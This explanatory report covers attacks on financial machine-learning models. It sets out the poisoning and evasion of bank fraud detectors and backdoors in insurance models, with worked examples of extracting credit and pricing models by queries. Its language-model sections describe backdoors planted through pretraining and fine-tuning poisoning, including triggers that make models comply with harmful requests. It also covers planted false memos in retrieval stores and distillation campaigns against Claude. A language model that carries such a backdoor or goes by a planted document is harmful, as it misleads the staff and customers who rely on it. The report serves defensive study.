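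Two results suggest that retraining contributed only modestly to the damage. First, retraining every week and every two weeks gave much the same results, whereas more frequent retraining should have helped the thief if poisoning did most of the damage. The one clear exception was the white-box thief against the neural network, who stole €729,000 to €914,000 with weekly retraining and €461,000 to €555,000 with the slower schedule. Second, the thieves without full knowledge got only about 55 to 114 frauds into a data set of nearly 476,000 transfers. The bank gave recent transfers more weight, but a six-month-old transfer still counted for 37% as much as a new one.

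The study is therefore strong evidence that a patient thief can keep evading a detector, but weaker evidence that the thief can corrupt it. It doesn't refute Lunghi and colleagues' argument that outsiders would struggle to inject enough transactions to change how a payment model behaves.

Paladini and colleagues also assume that the bank protects a victim only if its detector flags a transfer, so no victim notices a theft and reports it during the two months. Malware can change what a victim sees in her browser, but a paper statement or a declined card would still alert her, and most people would notice losing €34,000. Customer reports would stop some attacks early and correct labels before later retrainings, so the simulation probably overstates thefts from customers who check their accounts.

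A more skilled thief, though, might do better than theirs. In his 2021–22 master's thesis, *Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, Ventura combined several models into one Oracle and gave the thief control of more features. With full knowledge and a conservative strategy, the thief took between €975,000 and more than €2.5 million from only 15 victims when he sent the money within Italy. Transfers abroad, which look more suspicious, brought in €70,000 to €175,000. With partial knowledge, the detection rate stayed between 0% and 50%.

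Biarese found that gradient-based attacks stole far less than those that rely on the Oracle's answers, except when the attacker had full knowledge. But Ventura, Biarese and the team behind the 2023 study all worked at the Politecnico di Milano, and Michele Carminati supervised both theses. Researchers elsewhere have apparently done little to test the idea. The 2025 survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* still lists gradual poisoning over several rounds of learning as a topic for future research.

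An attacker who can't control the labels can still poison a model in principle. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) presents an attack for someone who can add records but not choose their labels. Each planted record has to look ordinary, and together they must not noticeably reduce the model's accuracy on other cases. The attack worked on four applications and got past existing defences. The attacker's goal was to make the model misjudge one chosen case, which is easier than moving the threshold for everyone.

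### Training on artificial frauds

Paladini and colleagues also tested a form of adversarial training as a defence. The bank picks genuine transfers at random and keeps the amount and time, which a thief would try to make look normal. It replaces the details a thief can't easily copy, such as the recipient's account and the network connection. If the detector accepts the altered transfer, the bank adds it to the training data, labelled as fraud, and retrains the detector.

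The defence's effect on the black-box thief depended heavily on the detector. The average amount he stole fell from €187,000 to about €1,300 with XGBoost and from €55,000 to €4,000 with the random forest, but he still stole €114,000 with the neural network. With the random forest combined with an anomaly detector, the amount fell only from €53,000 to €49,000. Against the white-box thief, the defence cut the amount stolen by 18% to 84%. The study's introduction gives 31.89% as the lowest saving, but in the detailed results that figure is an increase in the amount stolen from the combined detector.

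The defence also raised the number of false positives by 13.37% to 82.72%, depending on the detector. At a bank that processes 100,000 genuine transfers a day and flags 5% of them, this would mean about 670 to 4,100 extra alerts a day. Even 670 might cost too much to review if the defence only prevents the theft of €55,000 over two months. The defence might be worthwhile for a bank with many more than 30 victims.

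The defence worked mainly by catching the first theft. Once a thief had got one transfer through, the amounts he stole often grew about as fast as they did without the defence. The researchers didn't test a thief who adapts to the defence, for example by sending money to an account the victim already pays.

### Why outlier filters miss these frauds

An outlier filter removes training records that look unlike the rest, which works well against clumsy poisoning. The thief in the simulation, however, chose amounts and times typical of his victim. He then discarded about nine in ten of his candidate transfers because the Oracle flagged them as suspicious, so the ones he kept were in effect selected to look normal.

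Paladini and colleagues tested two such filters and found no consistent benefit. The change in the average amount stolen ranged from a 32% fall to a 46% rise, depending on the detector and the thief's knowledge. They attribute these swings to the random choice of victims. A filter might catch a slow attack once the amounts have drifted far from the customer's old habits, but by then the thief has taken much of the money.

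Models that set insurance premiums face a similar problem, although they predict an amount instead of choosing between two classes. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) considers attackers who balance damage to the model against the risk of detection. Their planted records got past existing defences, some of which left the model worse off than having no defence. The paper proposes BayesClean, which rejects records according to where they fall within the model's range of uncertainty. It reduced the damage, but an insurer would have to check that it doesn't also discard the records of unusual but honest customers, which are the ones most needed for training.

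### Backdoors and altered scoring code

A backdoor makes a model give an answer chosen by the attacker when it receives a rare combination of inputs, called the trigger. The attacker plants the backdoor by adding training records that contain the trigger and are labelled with that answer. If no real record has the trigger with a different label, the model can learn to give that answer whenever the trigger appears. It behaves normally in every other case, so ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal the backdoor.

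An attacker needs access twice, once to plant the records and once to submit a case with the trigger. An insider at an insurer can do both if he or a friend also applies for a policy. The trigger must then consist of answers an applicant can give without raising suspicion. Body weight would work better than a car's weight, which the insurer can look up.

Kühlem, Otten and colleagues (2024) tested backdoors on insurance data in *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT*. Several of them work for Debeka, a German insurer. They trained a neural network and a tree-based model on each of two public data sets. One had 13,904 health insurance records, used to predict claim amounts, and the other had 15,420 car claims, 923 of them fraudulent. The backdoors worked well on the models for one data set, even with few planted records, but poorly on the models for the other. The origin of the health data is unknown.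 The attack can therefore work on models trained on insurance data, but an insurer can't infer from these results how vulnerable its own model is.

Backdoors may be harder to plant in a tree model if every final group of cases must contain a large number of records. In Kühlem's tree model for health insurance, the minimum was 27. An attacker who planted fewer records than that couldn't get a group for the trigger alone, so genuine records would dilute the effect. However, a larger minimum would also stop the model from learning about small groups of real customers.

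The choice of trigger affects how easily a firm can find it. *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (2023) used values outside the normal range, which no honest customer would enter by accident. *CatBack* (2025) notes that such triggers are easy to find as outliers. A range check on the training data would remove an age of 190, for example. A trigger made of ordinary values in an unusual combination is harder to find, because many honest customers are also unusual in some way.

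An insider with access to the scoring code can hide a rule in it without poisoning any data, as in Hall's watermark attack. The rule is outside the model, so retraining doesn't remove it.

The firm can look for such rules by regularly rescoring last month's real applications on a separate system built from reviewed code. Any application that used the hidden rule will get a different result. Invented test cases are much less useful because they probably won't contain the trigger. This check doesn't find a backdoor planted in the training data, because the rebuilt model contains the backdoor too.

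### Checking rows and labels

A firm can test a new batch of training records by its effect. Let *D* be the existing data, *B* the new batch and *T* a set of cases that staff have carefully checked. The firm trains one model with the batch and one without it, and compares their errors on *T*:

harm(*B*) = error of the model trained on *D* and *B* − error of the model trained on *D* alone.

If the harm is clearly above zero, the firm sets the batch aside and searches it for bad rows. This should catch an attack that flips 5% of all labels. It would miss the 50 relabelled dentists unless *T* contained enough dentists, and a backdoor unless *T* contained the trigger. A batch that reflects a real change in customers' behaviour may also look harmful if the trusted cases are old.

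Comparing labels with their original source is better protection against insiders. The dishonest analyst can mark 50 defaulted loans as repaid, but the accounts still show that the money never arrived. If the lender derives its labels from the accounts each time it retrains, the analyst would have to falsify the accounts too. The lender can also require a second person to approve changes to old labels, and stop the person who edits the data from deploying the model. Many firms already have similar fraud controls for payments.

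Poisoning by outsiders is a harder problem for banks, because they have no independent record of which transfers were genuine and can only wait for complaints. If a bank held new transfers labelled "genuine" out of training for 60 days, many victims would report their losses before the model learned from those transfers. However, the model would also adapt more slowly when honest customers change their habits.

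When a report does arrive, the bank should also check the customer's other recent transfers and other customers' payments to the same account. In the earlier example, these checks make the difference between a threshold of £840 and one of £525.

### Language models and the 250 documents

Language models offer attackers more places to plant data. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes, among others, attacks on pretraining, fine-tuning, human feedback and the documents a model looks up while answering. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a developer trains the model on a huge amount of text, much of it from the public web. Fine-tuning then adapts the model with a much smaller set of examples.

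Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned documents whatever the model's size. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed a fixed share of the pretraining data, which would make larger models harder to poison. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, each with a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. A successful backdoor would make the model produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in its input.

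The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. The researchers taught a model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. This result is probably more relevant to banks and insurers, because few of them pretrain language models. A contractor who writes a few hundred examples for fine-tuning a claims assistant might be able to plant a backdoor, however many clean examples the insurer adds.

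But 250 documents isn't a general figure for poisoning AI. The models tested were smaller than today's leading ones, and producing gibberish is a simple behaviour. In another test, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They also didn't test fraud detectors, which are far smaller and learn from rows of numbers, so the result shouldn't be applied to them.

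*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tracked backdoors through these later stages in models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. In one test on the largest model, the attack succeeded about 1% of the time after pretraining, 16% after the first stage of fine-tuning and 12.5% at the end. The final figure varied from 2% to 22% across three runs. Another kind of poisoned text almost never worked. So later training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor and can strengthen it, but success rates were much lower than the gibberish experiment might suggest. Theorists haven't settled the role of scale either. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) cites both the near-constant finding and newer work in which the damage depends on the poisoned share.

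A bank that buys a model can't inspect its pretraining data, and filtering the training examples the bank adds may not be enough. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) created poisoned data that survived 11 defences, including one that paraphrased every example. They recommend auditing the finished model as well.

### Planted documents in retrieval stores

Many firms let a language model search their documents instead of training it on them. The software splits the documents into passages and stores them. When an employee asks a question, the software finds the passages that best match it and gives them to the model with the question. An attacker who can add a document to this retrieval store can change the answer without changing the model.

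Suppose an insurer's claims handlers ask an AI assistant which water-damage claims need an inspection. The manual requires one for every claim above £1,000. If someone plants a memo that gives the limit as £5,000, and its wording matches the question more closely than the manual's, the assistant may give the wrong limit to every handler who asks. Unlike prompt injection, this attack needs only a false fact and no hidden instructions, so a filter that looks for suspicious commands would find nothing.

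A planted document takes effect as soon as the software stores it, whereas poisoned training data has no effect until the next retraining. The document is also much easier to remove, because once the insurer finds and deletes it, the next answer will be correct. To fix a poisoned model, the insurer would have to find the bad examples and train again from a clean version.

An outsider's chance of success depends mostly on which documents the firm puts in the store. If the assistant searches customers' emails and attachments together with internal manuals, any claimant can add a document by sending one. The insurer can prevent this by keeping the two apart, so that the assistant answers questions about company rules only from documents that named employees have approved. The assistant should also show the source of each answer, so that a handler who sees that the £5,000 limit comes from an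 unfamiliar memo can check it before paying.

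## Copying a model by building a surrogate

An attacker who can't reach a firm's training data may still be able to copy the model trained on it. If he trains a surrogate only on similar data, like the Oracle in the payment fraud experiments, the firm can't detect this. But the surrogate learns what fraud generally looks like, not where a particular bank has set its threshold. Model extraction captures such details because it uses the target model's outputs, but each query gives the firm a chance to notice the attacker.

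How good a copy has to be depends on its purpose. In *Careful What You Wish For*, a study of image classifiers, Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022) distinguish accuracy, how often the copy is correct, from fidelity, how often it agrees with the target. A rival lender would want accuracy, but a fraudster needs fidelity because he profits from the cases the target gets wrong.

### Solving for the weights

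Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that some models give themselves away after a few dozen queries. The simplest case is a logistic regression with *d* inputs that returns exact probabilities:

*f*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w_d* *x_d* + β)).

The attacker doesn't know the *d* weights or the constant β, so there are *d* + 1 unknowns. Converting the probability to log-odds removes the curve and leaves a plain sum:

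ln( *f*(*x*) / (1 − *f*(*x*)) ) = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w_d* *x_d* + β.

The attacker knows both the inputs and the probability the model returned, so each query gives him one linear equation in the model's weights. If he has *d* + 1 equations and none of them follows from the others, exactly one set of weights fits. If he has fewer, infinitely many sets fit.

A hypothetical model predicts default from income, in units of £10,000, and the number of missed payments. Because it has two inputs, an attacker needs three queries to copy it.

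| Query | Income | Missed payments | Probability returned | Log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.1824 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 0.0759 | −2.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.3318 | −0.7 |

Queries 1 and 2 differ by two units of income and the log-odds fall by 1, so the weight on income is −0.5. Queries 1 and 3 differ by one missed payment and the log-odds rise by 0.8, so the weight on missed payments is 0.8. Substituting the income weight into query 1 gives β = −0.5. The attacker can then calculate the model's answer for any applicant. For example, an applicant with £30,000 and two missed payments has log-odds of −0.4, or a 40% chance of default. If the third query had been an income of £60,000 with no missed payments, its answer would have followed from the first two, and the attacker would have learned nothing about missed payments.

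The number of queries needed does not depend on the size of the training set, so a model fitted to a million loans is no harder to copy than one fitted to a thousand. Tramèr and colleagues tried the attack on logistic regressions trained on public data. The attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the originals on every case tested. At the minimum price Google then charged for predictions, copying a model cost less than ten cents.

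Many credit models divide income or age into bands before applying weights, which hides the inputs the weights apply to. Amazon's prediction service did the same, but the researchers found where a band ended by changing one field gradually until the output jumped. They copied one such model, which predicted people's incomes, with 1,485 queries that cost $0.15. They had trained all the target models themselves, in their own accounts, so these results concern the services' design and not any firm's actual model.

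### Decision trees, rounded scores and yes-or-no answers

Equation solving fails on a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of questions into final groups called leaves. Every case in a leaf gets the same answer, so small changes to the input usually don't change the output. But the services returned a confidence value with many decimals that often differed from leaf to leaf, so Tramèr and colleagues used it to identify leaves. They started from a random case and varied one field at a time to find where the confidence value changed. These points marked the edges of the leaf and showed which inputs would reach neighbouring leaves. They repeated the search until they had visited every leaf.

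An attacker could copy a decision tree with 26 leaves, trained on 1,000 German credit records, using 1,722 queries. The number fell to 1,150 when the service accepted incomplete records, because the tree stops at the first missing field it needs and returns its answer for that point. An attacker can therefore start with an empty record and uncover the tree from the top. Larger trees took far more queries. One with 318 leaves took 29,609 with incomplete records and 101,057 without them.

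Rounding the scores gives a logistic regression only limited protection. If the invented model above returned whole percentages (18%, 8% and 33%), the attacker would calculate weights of −0.46 and 0.81. For the applicant with £30,000 and two missed payments, his copy would predict 41% instead of 40%. In the tests, which used related models that choose among several classes, rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack but left it far more effective than one that relied on the model's decisions alone. Trees were more affected by rounding. For most of them, rounding to three or four places spoiled the attack because different leaves began to share a label.

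If the model answers only yes or no, the attacker has to search for the boundary between approval and refusal. Suppose the invented lender refuses anyone whose chance of default is above 30%. For applicants with no missed payments, the attacker tries an income halfway between £0 and £64,000 and keeps halving the range. After six answers, he knows the cut-off is between £6,000 and £7,000. Six more answers, for applicants with one missed payment, place it between £22,000 and £23,000. A missed payment therefore raises the income needed by about £16,000. The attacker now knows roughly who gets a loan, but not each applicant's probability of default.

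The table gives the query costs that Tramèr and colleagues measured. The neural networks were small, with 20 units in their single hidden layer.

| Target | Answers returned | Queries | Agreement with the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regressions | Exact probabilities | 41 on average | 100% |
| Logistic regressions | Decisions only | 827 on average | Over 99% |
| German credit tree | Exact confidence | 1,150 | 100% |
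| Neural networks | Exact probabilities | 5,410 on average | Over 99.9% |
| Neural networks | Decisions only | 108,200 on average | 99.2% |

Hiding the scores meant that copying took about 20 times as many queries. The increase is a serious obstacle for someone who has to file 827 loan applications, but it hardly matters on a service that answers ten queries a second. The team didn't try to copy decision trees from decisions alone, and it didn't test random forests at all, though it suspected that they would be harder to copy. This gap matters to banks because many of the fraud detectors in the earlier experiments were random forests.

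### Mixing copying with attacks

An attacker with a limited number of queries has to decide how many to use for building the surrogate and how many for the attack. Earlier work assumed that the attacker would finish the surrogate before attacking, but didn't specify when to switch. In *AMEBA* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and Lucchese, 2021), a program chooses after every query whether to use the next one for the surrogate or the attack.

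The program treats the choice as a gambler's problem with two slot machines. "Train" sends the target an ordinary case and adds its answer to the surrogate's training data. It counts as a success if the surrogate's accuracy improves. "Attack" alters a case until it fools the surrogate, then sends it to the target, and succeeds if the target is fooled too. For each action *a* the program keeps a count of successes *S* and failures *F*, both starting at 1, and before every query draws

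θ*ₐ* ~ Beta(*Sₐ*, *Fₐ*),

a random number that tends to lie near the action's success rate so far and varies less as evidence accumulates. It takes the action with the higher draw. After 30 successes in 50 attacks, draws for "attack" centre on about 0.60. After 3 successes in 20 rounds of training, draws for "train" centre on about 0.18, so the program almost always attacks. If the attacks start to fail, their draws fall too and it goes back to training.

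Calzavara and colleagues allowed 1,000 queries, including 100 for a first rough surrogate, and compared AMEBA with 15 fixed switching points. Against a random-forest spam filter, AMEBA achieved 395 successful evasions, compared with 245 for the best fixed switching point. With larger alterations allowed, the figures were 560 and 462. On wine-quality data the gap was smaller, at 241 and 230. But an attacker wouldn't know the best switching point in advance, so AMEBA would be useful even if it only matched that result.

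On the spam data, 78% to 84% of AMEBA's attacks on a random forest worked, even though the surrogate was a simple linear model. So an attacker doesn't need a faithful copy to evade a model some of the time. That may not be often enough for fraud, since a thief who succeeds 80% of the time but loses the account at the first blocked payment gets four payments through on average. In the experiments, a failed attack only used up one query, the attacker could submit any values within a distance limit, and misclassification in either direction counted as success. None of the data was financial. AMEBA is a good reason not to assume that copying and evasion happen in separate phases, but its success rates are weak evidence of how well such attacks would work against banks.

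### What a competitor gets

Extraction does the most commercial damage to firms that sell predictions, such as those that sell credit or fraud scores to banks. Tramèr and colleagues point out that a customer who needs more than 1,150 answers from the German credit tree saves money by copying it. A bank that uses its model only for its own decisions has no prediction sales to lose.

Insurers have more reason to worry about rivals, because a copied pricing model amounts to a price list. But a premium includes the insurer's costs and profit margin as well as the expected claims, so the rival learns what the insurer charges, not what it expects the customer to cost. The copy also goes out of date when the insurer changes its prices. And a rival that set its premiums, say, 2% below the copied ones would select its customers poorly, because it would tend to win those whose premium the copy had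 underestimated and lose many of those whose premium it had overestimated.

### How much a copy helps a fraudster

Tramèr and colleagues argue that secrecy matters for a fraud detector because an attacker who learns the model can often evade it. The bank transfer experiments support this only for a perfect copy. An attacker with one was never caught, while knowing the bank's features or training data added little. The experiments did not test a very good but imperfect copy, which is what extraction usually produces.

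Such a copy may be less useful than its overall rate of agreement with the target suggests. In the 2016 tests of models with several classes, copies agreed with their targets more often on ordinary cases than on random ones. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that ordinary cases mostly lie far from the boundary between classes. A fraudster works close to that boundary because he wants to take as much as he can without being blocked. If 5% of payments are close to the threshold and all the copy's mistakes are among them, a copy with 99% overall agreement is wrong about one in five of those payments.

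Getting to 99% would also be hard. Tramèr and colleagues distinguish direct queries, in which the attacker sets the features, from indirect ones, in which he supplies raw data and the system computes the features. A thief making payments is in about the worst position to copy a model, because payments are indirect queries that return only a yes or a no, and after a no he may lose the use of the card.

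However, even the least informed attacker in the transfer experiments already had plenty of the bank's old data. The reinforcement-learning attack on card payments suggests that someone who starts with nothing would gain more from the target model's outputs, though that attack made slow progress against a random forest. The threat is more serious where a model returns scores through a data connection, such as to business clients, because a criminal who passes as a client can submit thousands of cases without risking a card on each.

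### Leaks about people in the training data

Membership inference attacks try to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Some rely on the model's confidence, as Khaled and colleagues explain. Confidence tends to be higher for records the model was trained on than for similar new ones, so the attacker submits the person's record and concludes that it was in the training data if the confidence exceeds a cut-off.

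How much the attacker learns from this test depends on its false alarm rate. Suppose one in ten of the people he checks was in the training data. If the test flags 70% of those who were in the data but also 50% of those who were not, only 13% of the people it flags were in the data, barely more than the 10% he would have guessed without it. If it flags just 1% of those who were not in the data, the figure rises to 89%.

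The attacker also needs to have most of the person's record already, including fields such as credit history. From a general lending model, he learns only that the person once borrowed from that bank. The harm is greater when being in the training data is itself sensitive. If a lender trained a model only on customers in debt arrangements, confirming that someone was in the data would reveal that they had been in financial trouble.

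The easiest models to copy probably reveal the least about individuals. A logistic regression with 50 inputs reduces 200,000 loans to 51 numbers, which can hold little detail about any one borrower. Kernel logistic regression, by contrast, stores some of its training records in the formula itself. Tramèr and colleagues copied one such model that stored 20 images of handwritten digits, and the copy contained recognisable versions of them. None of the commercial services they reviewed offered this type of model.

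They also extracted a face recognition model with 41,216 queries and used the copy to reconstruct the faces of all 40 people in its training data. Reconstructing them by querying the original model would have taken about 800,000 queries. That model had one output for each person, whereas the software banks use at account opening compares two pictures and may never have been trained on the bank's customers.

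### Reasons, quotes and public filings

Financial firms disclose some information about how their models work, in some cases because the law requires it. In the United States, a refused loan applicant is entitled to know the main reasons. A reason such as "too many recent missed payments" shows which field mattered and in which direction, but not how much. Someone who collected many refusal letters could guess how the fields rank in importance, but that ranking is seldom surprising for a credit model.

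A counterfactual explanation reveals more. It tells the applicant what would have changed the decision, for example "we would have approved you with an income of £23,000". In the invented model above, that single sentence replaces the six queries needed to find the cut-off for people with one missed payment. Some methods look for the smallest overall change to all the fields at once. For a linear model, if "smallest" means straight-line distance, that change runs exactly in the direction of the weights:

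*x′* − *x* = *k* · *w*, for some number *k*.

The applicant then knows the direction of the boundary and one point on it, which together fix the whole boundary, so a single explanation would reveal who gets a loan and who doesn't. In practice the leak is smaller, because many lenders' models aren't linear and a useful explanation changes only one or two fields, leaving out those the applicant can't change, such as age. The lender can reduce the leak further by rounding the figure or giving a range. But rounding makes the advice least reliable for applicants just below the boundary, who most need it to be precise.

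Insurance quotes are the richest source, because each is a precise number rather than a decision. Insurers often calculate a premium by multiplying a base price by a factor for each characteristic:

premium = base × *r*(age) × *r*(car) × *r*(area) × …

Taking logarithms turns the product of pricing factors into a sum, so the equation-solving attack applies almost unchanged. If a quote rises from £400 to £520 when only the age band changes, the factor between the two bands is 1.3. For ten characteristics with ten bands each, one base quote and 90 variations are enough to recover all the factors, if they don't depend on one another. Tree-based pricing models can also be copied. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding the confidence value did nothing to protect trees that predict an amount, since the amount itself identifies the leaf. Extracting one such tree, which was trained on medical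 data and had 49 leaves, took 1,788 queries.

A price-comparison site makes it even easier to copy an insurer's pricing formula, because one completed form returns quotes from many insurers. Quotes may include discounts, commission and price tests that aren't part of the formula, but a rival who collects enough of them can average out much of this noise. In many American states the rival may not need to, because insurers file their rating plans with the regulator and the public can read a large part of them, so copying the formula reveals little that was secret.

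So the main remaining secrets are the fraud detector, the rules that send claims to an investigator, the exact thresholds and the outcomes in the training data. Customers see few of the fraud team's decisions, and the team has good reason not to explain them. Secrecy was already a weak protection for pricing and credit models, since a driver, for example, knows without a surrogate that stating a lower mileage will reduce his premium.

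### The copying of language models

Developers of language models reported extraction on a far larger scale in 2026. They call it distillation, the standard technique of training one model on another's outputs, and object when rivals use it without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million exchanges, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Some prompts asked Claude to write out its reasoning step by step, which would make useful training data. MiniMax moved almost half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

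Other developers made similar reports that month. Google cited an attack that used 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. OpenAI told a House of Representatives committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security.

By September the numbers were much higher. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists distillation among seven kinds of misuse the company had disrupted since December. According to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Anthropic attributed to Alibaba more than 151 million exchanges made through more than 3,500 accounts between May and July. That is about 43,000 exchanges per account, compared with fewer than 700 in the February figures.

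The company making these accusations has a commercial interest in them and argued in the same February post for restricting chip exports to China. Alibaba did not immediately respond, and China has rejected the claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, support the accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names six companies. Large-scale copying probably took place, but how much it helped is less clear, because the number of exchanges does not measure what the copier's model learned. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale"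 campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

None of this is evidence that anyone has copied a bank's credit or fraud model. The motive is different, because a general language model is worth a great deal to a rival developer, while one bank's scorecard is worth little to anyone else. The query counts are not comparable either, because copying a scorecard may take only dozens of queries.

The reports do matter to banks that let staff use outside chatbots. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* describes Anthropic's claim that Moonshot secretly forwarded nearly 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and presented the replies as its own. The requests included sensitive information. An employee who pasted a customer's file into such a service would have disclosed it to a second company without the bank or the customer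 knowing.

### Limits, rounding and monitoring

Rate limits slow down copying by one customer, but not by many working together. With a limit of five quotes a day, one person would need almost a year to copy the 49-leaf tree, while 400 people, or one person with 400 identities, would need less than a day. Anthropic describes a single reseller network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, replaced banned accounts and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. Opening many bank accounts is harder because each requires an identity check, but most insurers will quote to anyone who fills in a form. Among honest users, the limit most affects brokers, who request quotes for many clients, and careful shoppers who want to see what a higher excess would save them.

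Giving less detailed answers does little harm where nobody needs the detail. A cardholder doesn't need to see a fraud score, so the bank can leave it out. A shop that pays for fraud scores uses them to decide which orders to check, and with only yes-or-no answers it would have to accept the vendor's threshold. An insurer has to show customers the premium. It could round premiums to the nearest £5, but this would cost the customer or the insurer up to £2.50 a policy, and an attacker could still work out most of the pricing formula. Adding random noise would make copying harder, but two identical customers would pay different prices, and the insurer would have trouble explaining why.

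Refusing incomplete forms is less burdensome, though it slightly inconveniences people who want a rough quote before they have looked up all the details. It would have raised the number of queries needed to copy the German credit tree by half and more than tripled the number for the 318-leaf tree.

Query monitoring looks for patterns that no single request reveals. Anthropic mentions high volume on a narrow topic, repetitive prompts, and accounts that share payment methods or act in coordination. An insurer would look for a series of forms that differ in one field at a time, or a series of incomes that each halve the remaining range. But honest customers also change one field at a time. Suppose an insurer quotes 200,000 people in a day, and 20 of them are copying its prices. A monitor that catches 90% of the copiers and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else would flag 18 copiers and about 1,000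 customers. Slowing those sessions down would be defensible, but refusing to quote would lose far more business than the copying.

Monitoring also misses copying that relies on answers already given to other people. Tom's Hardware reports that developers abroad have bought logs of other people's conversations with American models, held through legitimate accounts. A rival insurer could likewise ask a comparison site or a few hundred volunteers for quotes they had already received.

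A defence against evasion can make copying easier. Khaled and colleagues found that attackers could make copies of image models hardened by adversarial training that were up to 1.2 times as accurate as copies of models trained without it, using less than three-quarters of the queries. The copies also inherited some of the resistance to adversarial examples. Khaled and colleagues cite earlier work in which hardened models also leaked more about who was in the training data. Nobody has shown that the same holds for loan or payment records, but a lender that adopts adversarial training could check by trying to copy its own model before and after the change.

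## How the hosting environment changes the threat

An attacker who can get the model file doesn't need to copy the model with queries. Whether he can get it depends on the hosting environment, meaning where the model runs and who operates it. The environment also determines who can send inputs to the model, who sees its outputs and whose cases are later used to train it.

The table compares six common hosting arrangements. A quote page has its own row because it lets strangers query the model and usually gives them an exact price. It is not strictly a hosting location, since the model behind it may run on the insurer's own servers or on a vendor's.

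| Arrangement | Who can send inputs | Who sees outputs | Who can influence training data | Who can take or alter the model file |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Institution's own servers | Customers, through ordinary payments, applications and claims | Staff see scores, customers only decisions | Staff who handle data; customers weakly, through retraining | Developers, administrators and anyone who breaks into the network |
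| Institution's account with a cloud provider | The same customers, plus anyone with stolen access keys | The same people, plus anyone who can read the account's logs | The same people, plus anyone who can write to its storage | Holders of the right access keys; in principle, the provider's staff |
| Vendor's shared scoring service | All the vendor's clients and their customers | Clients often see scores, their customers only decisions | The vendor's staff; clients, through the outcomes they report | The vendor's staff and anyone who breaks into its systems |
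| Public quote page or interface | Anyone | Anyone, usually as an exact price | Almost nobody, because a quote has no outcome until someone buys | The same people as for the server behind it |
| Model on the customer's phone | The phone's owner | The phone's owner, including scores the app doesn't display | Developers; owners only if the app sends data back | Anyone who installs the app, though changes affect only his own phone |
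| General-purpose language model rented from a developer | Staff, and customers through messages and documents | Staff or customers, depending on the use | The developer; people who publish text online; the institution, if it fine-tunes the model | The developer's staff and anyone who breaks into its systems |

When a bank moves from its own servers to a cloud account, its customers have the same access as before. The main new danger is that a mistake in the account's settings can expose files to strangers. In 2019 an intruder used a misconfigured firewall to get into Capital One's storage at Amazon and copied data on about 106 million people, mostly from credit card applications. No model is known to have been taken, but a fraudster could train a surrogate model on records like these.

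### One fraud detector in three places

Suppose that a thief ordered the £900 transfer from the first example, which scored 0.93 against a threshold of 0.90.

If the fraud detector runs on the bank's own servers, the thief learns only that the bank held the transfer, and he has probably lost access to the account. To steal the model file, he would have to break in or bribe someone.

Suppose the bank buys its scores from a vendor that runs the same model for 20 banks and thousands of online shops. A criminal who registers as a shop can submit an invented payment and receive the score itself. He can then lower the amount, submit it again and see how far the score falls, without moving any money or losing a card. He still doesn't know each bank's threshold, because the vendor's clients set their own. The vendor can make this harder by checking new clients and looking for shops that request many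 scores but complete few sales.

The vendor's clients also report which payments turned out to be fraudulent, so a false client can submit false labels. If it submits 2,000 and the vendor trains on 500 million payments, the false labels make up 0.0004% of the data and could probably affect only a small group of similar payments. A dishonest analyst at one bank has less influence than before, because he can now falsify only his own bank's reports.

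Finally, if the bank puts the detector in its phone app, the thief can install the app, copy the model and test thousands of transfers on his own computer. This puts him in the position of Carminati's white-box attacker. If he can alter the app to report a score of 0.05 to the bank instead of 0.93, he may not need to find a transfer that evades the detector. A bank has little reason to put its whole fraud detector on phones, since the account history is on its servers, but some apps run identity checks on the phone.

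| Attack | Bank's own servers | Vendor's shared service | Customer's phone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evasion | Open | Open, and one method may work at many banks | Open, with unlimited practice |
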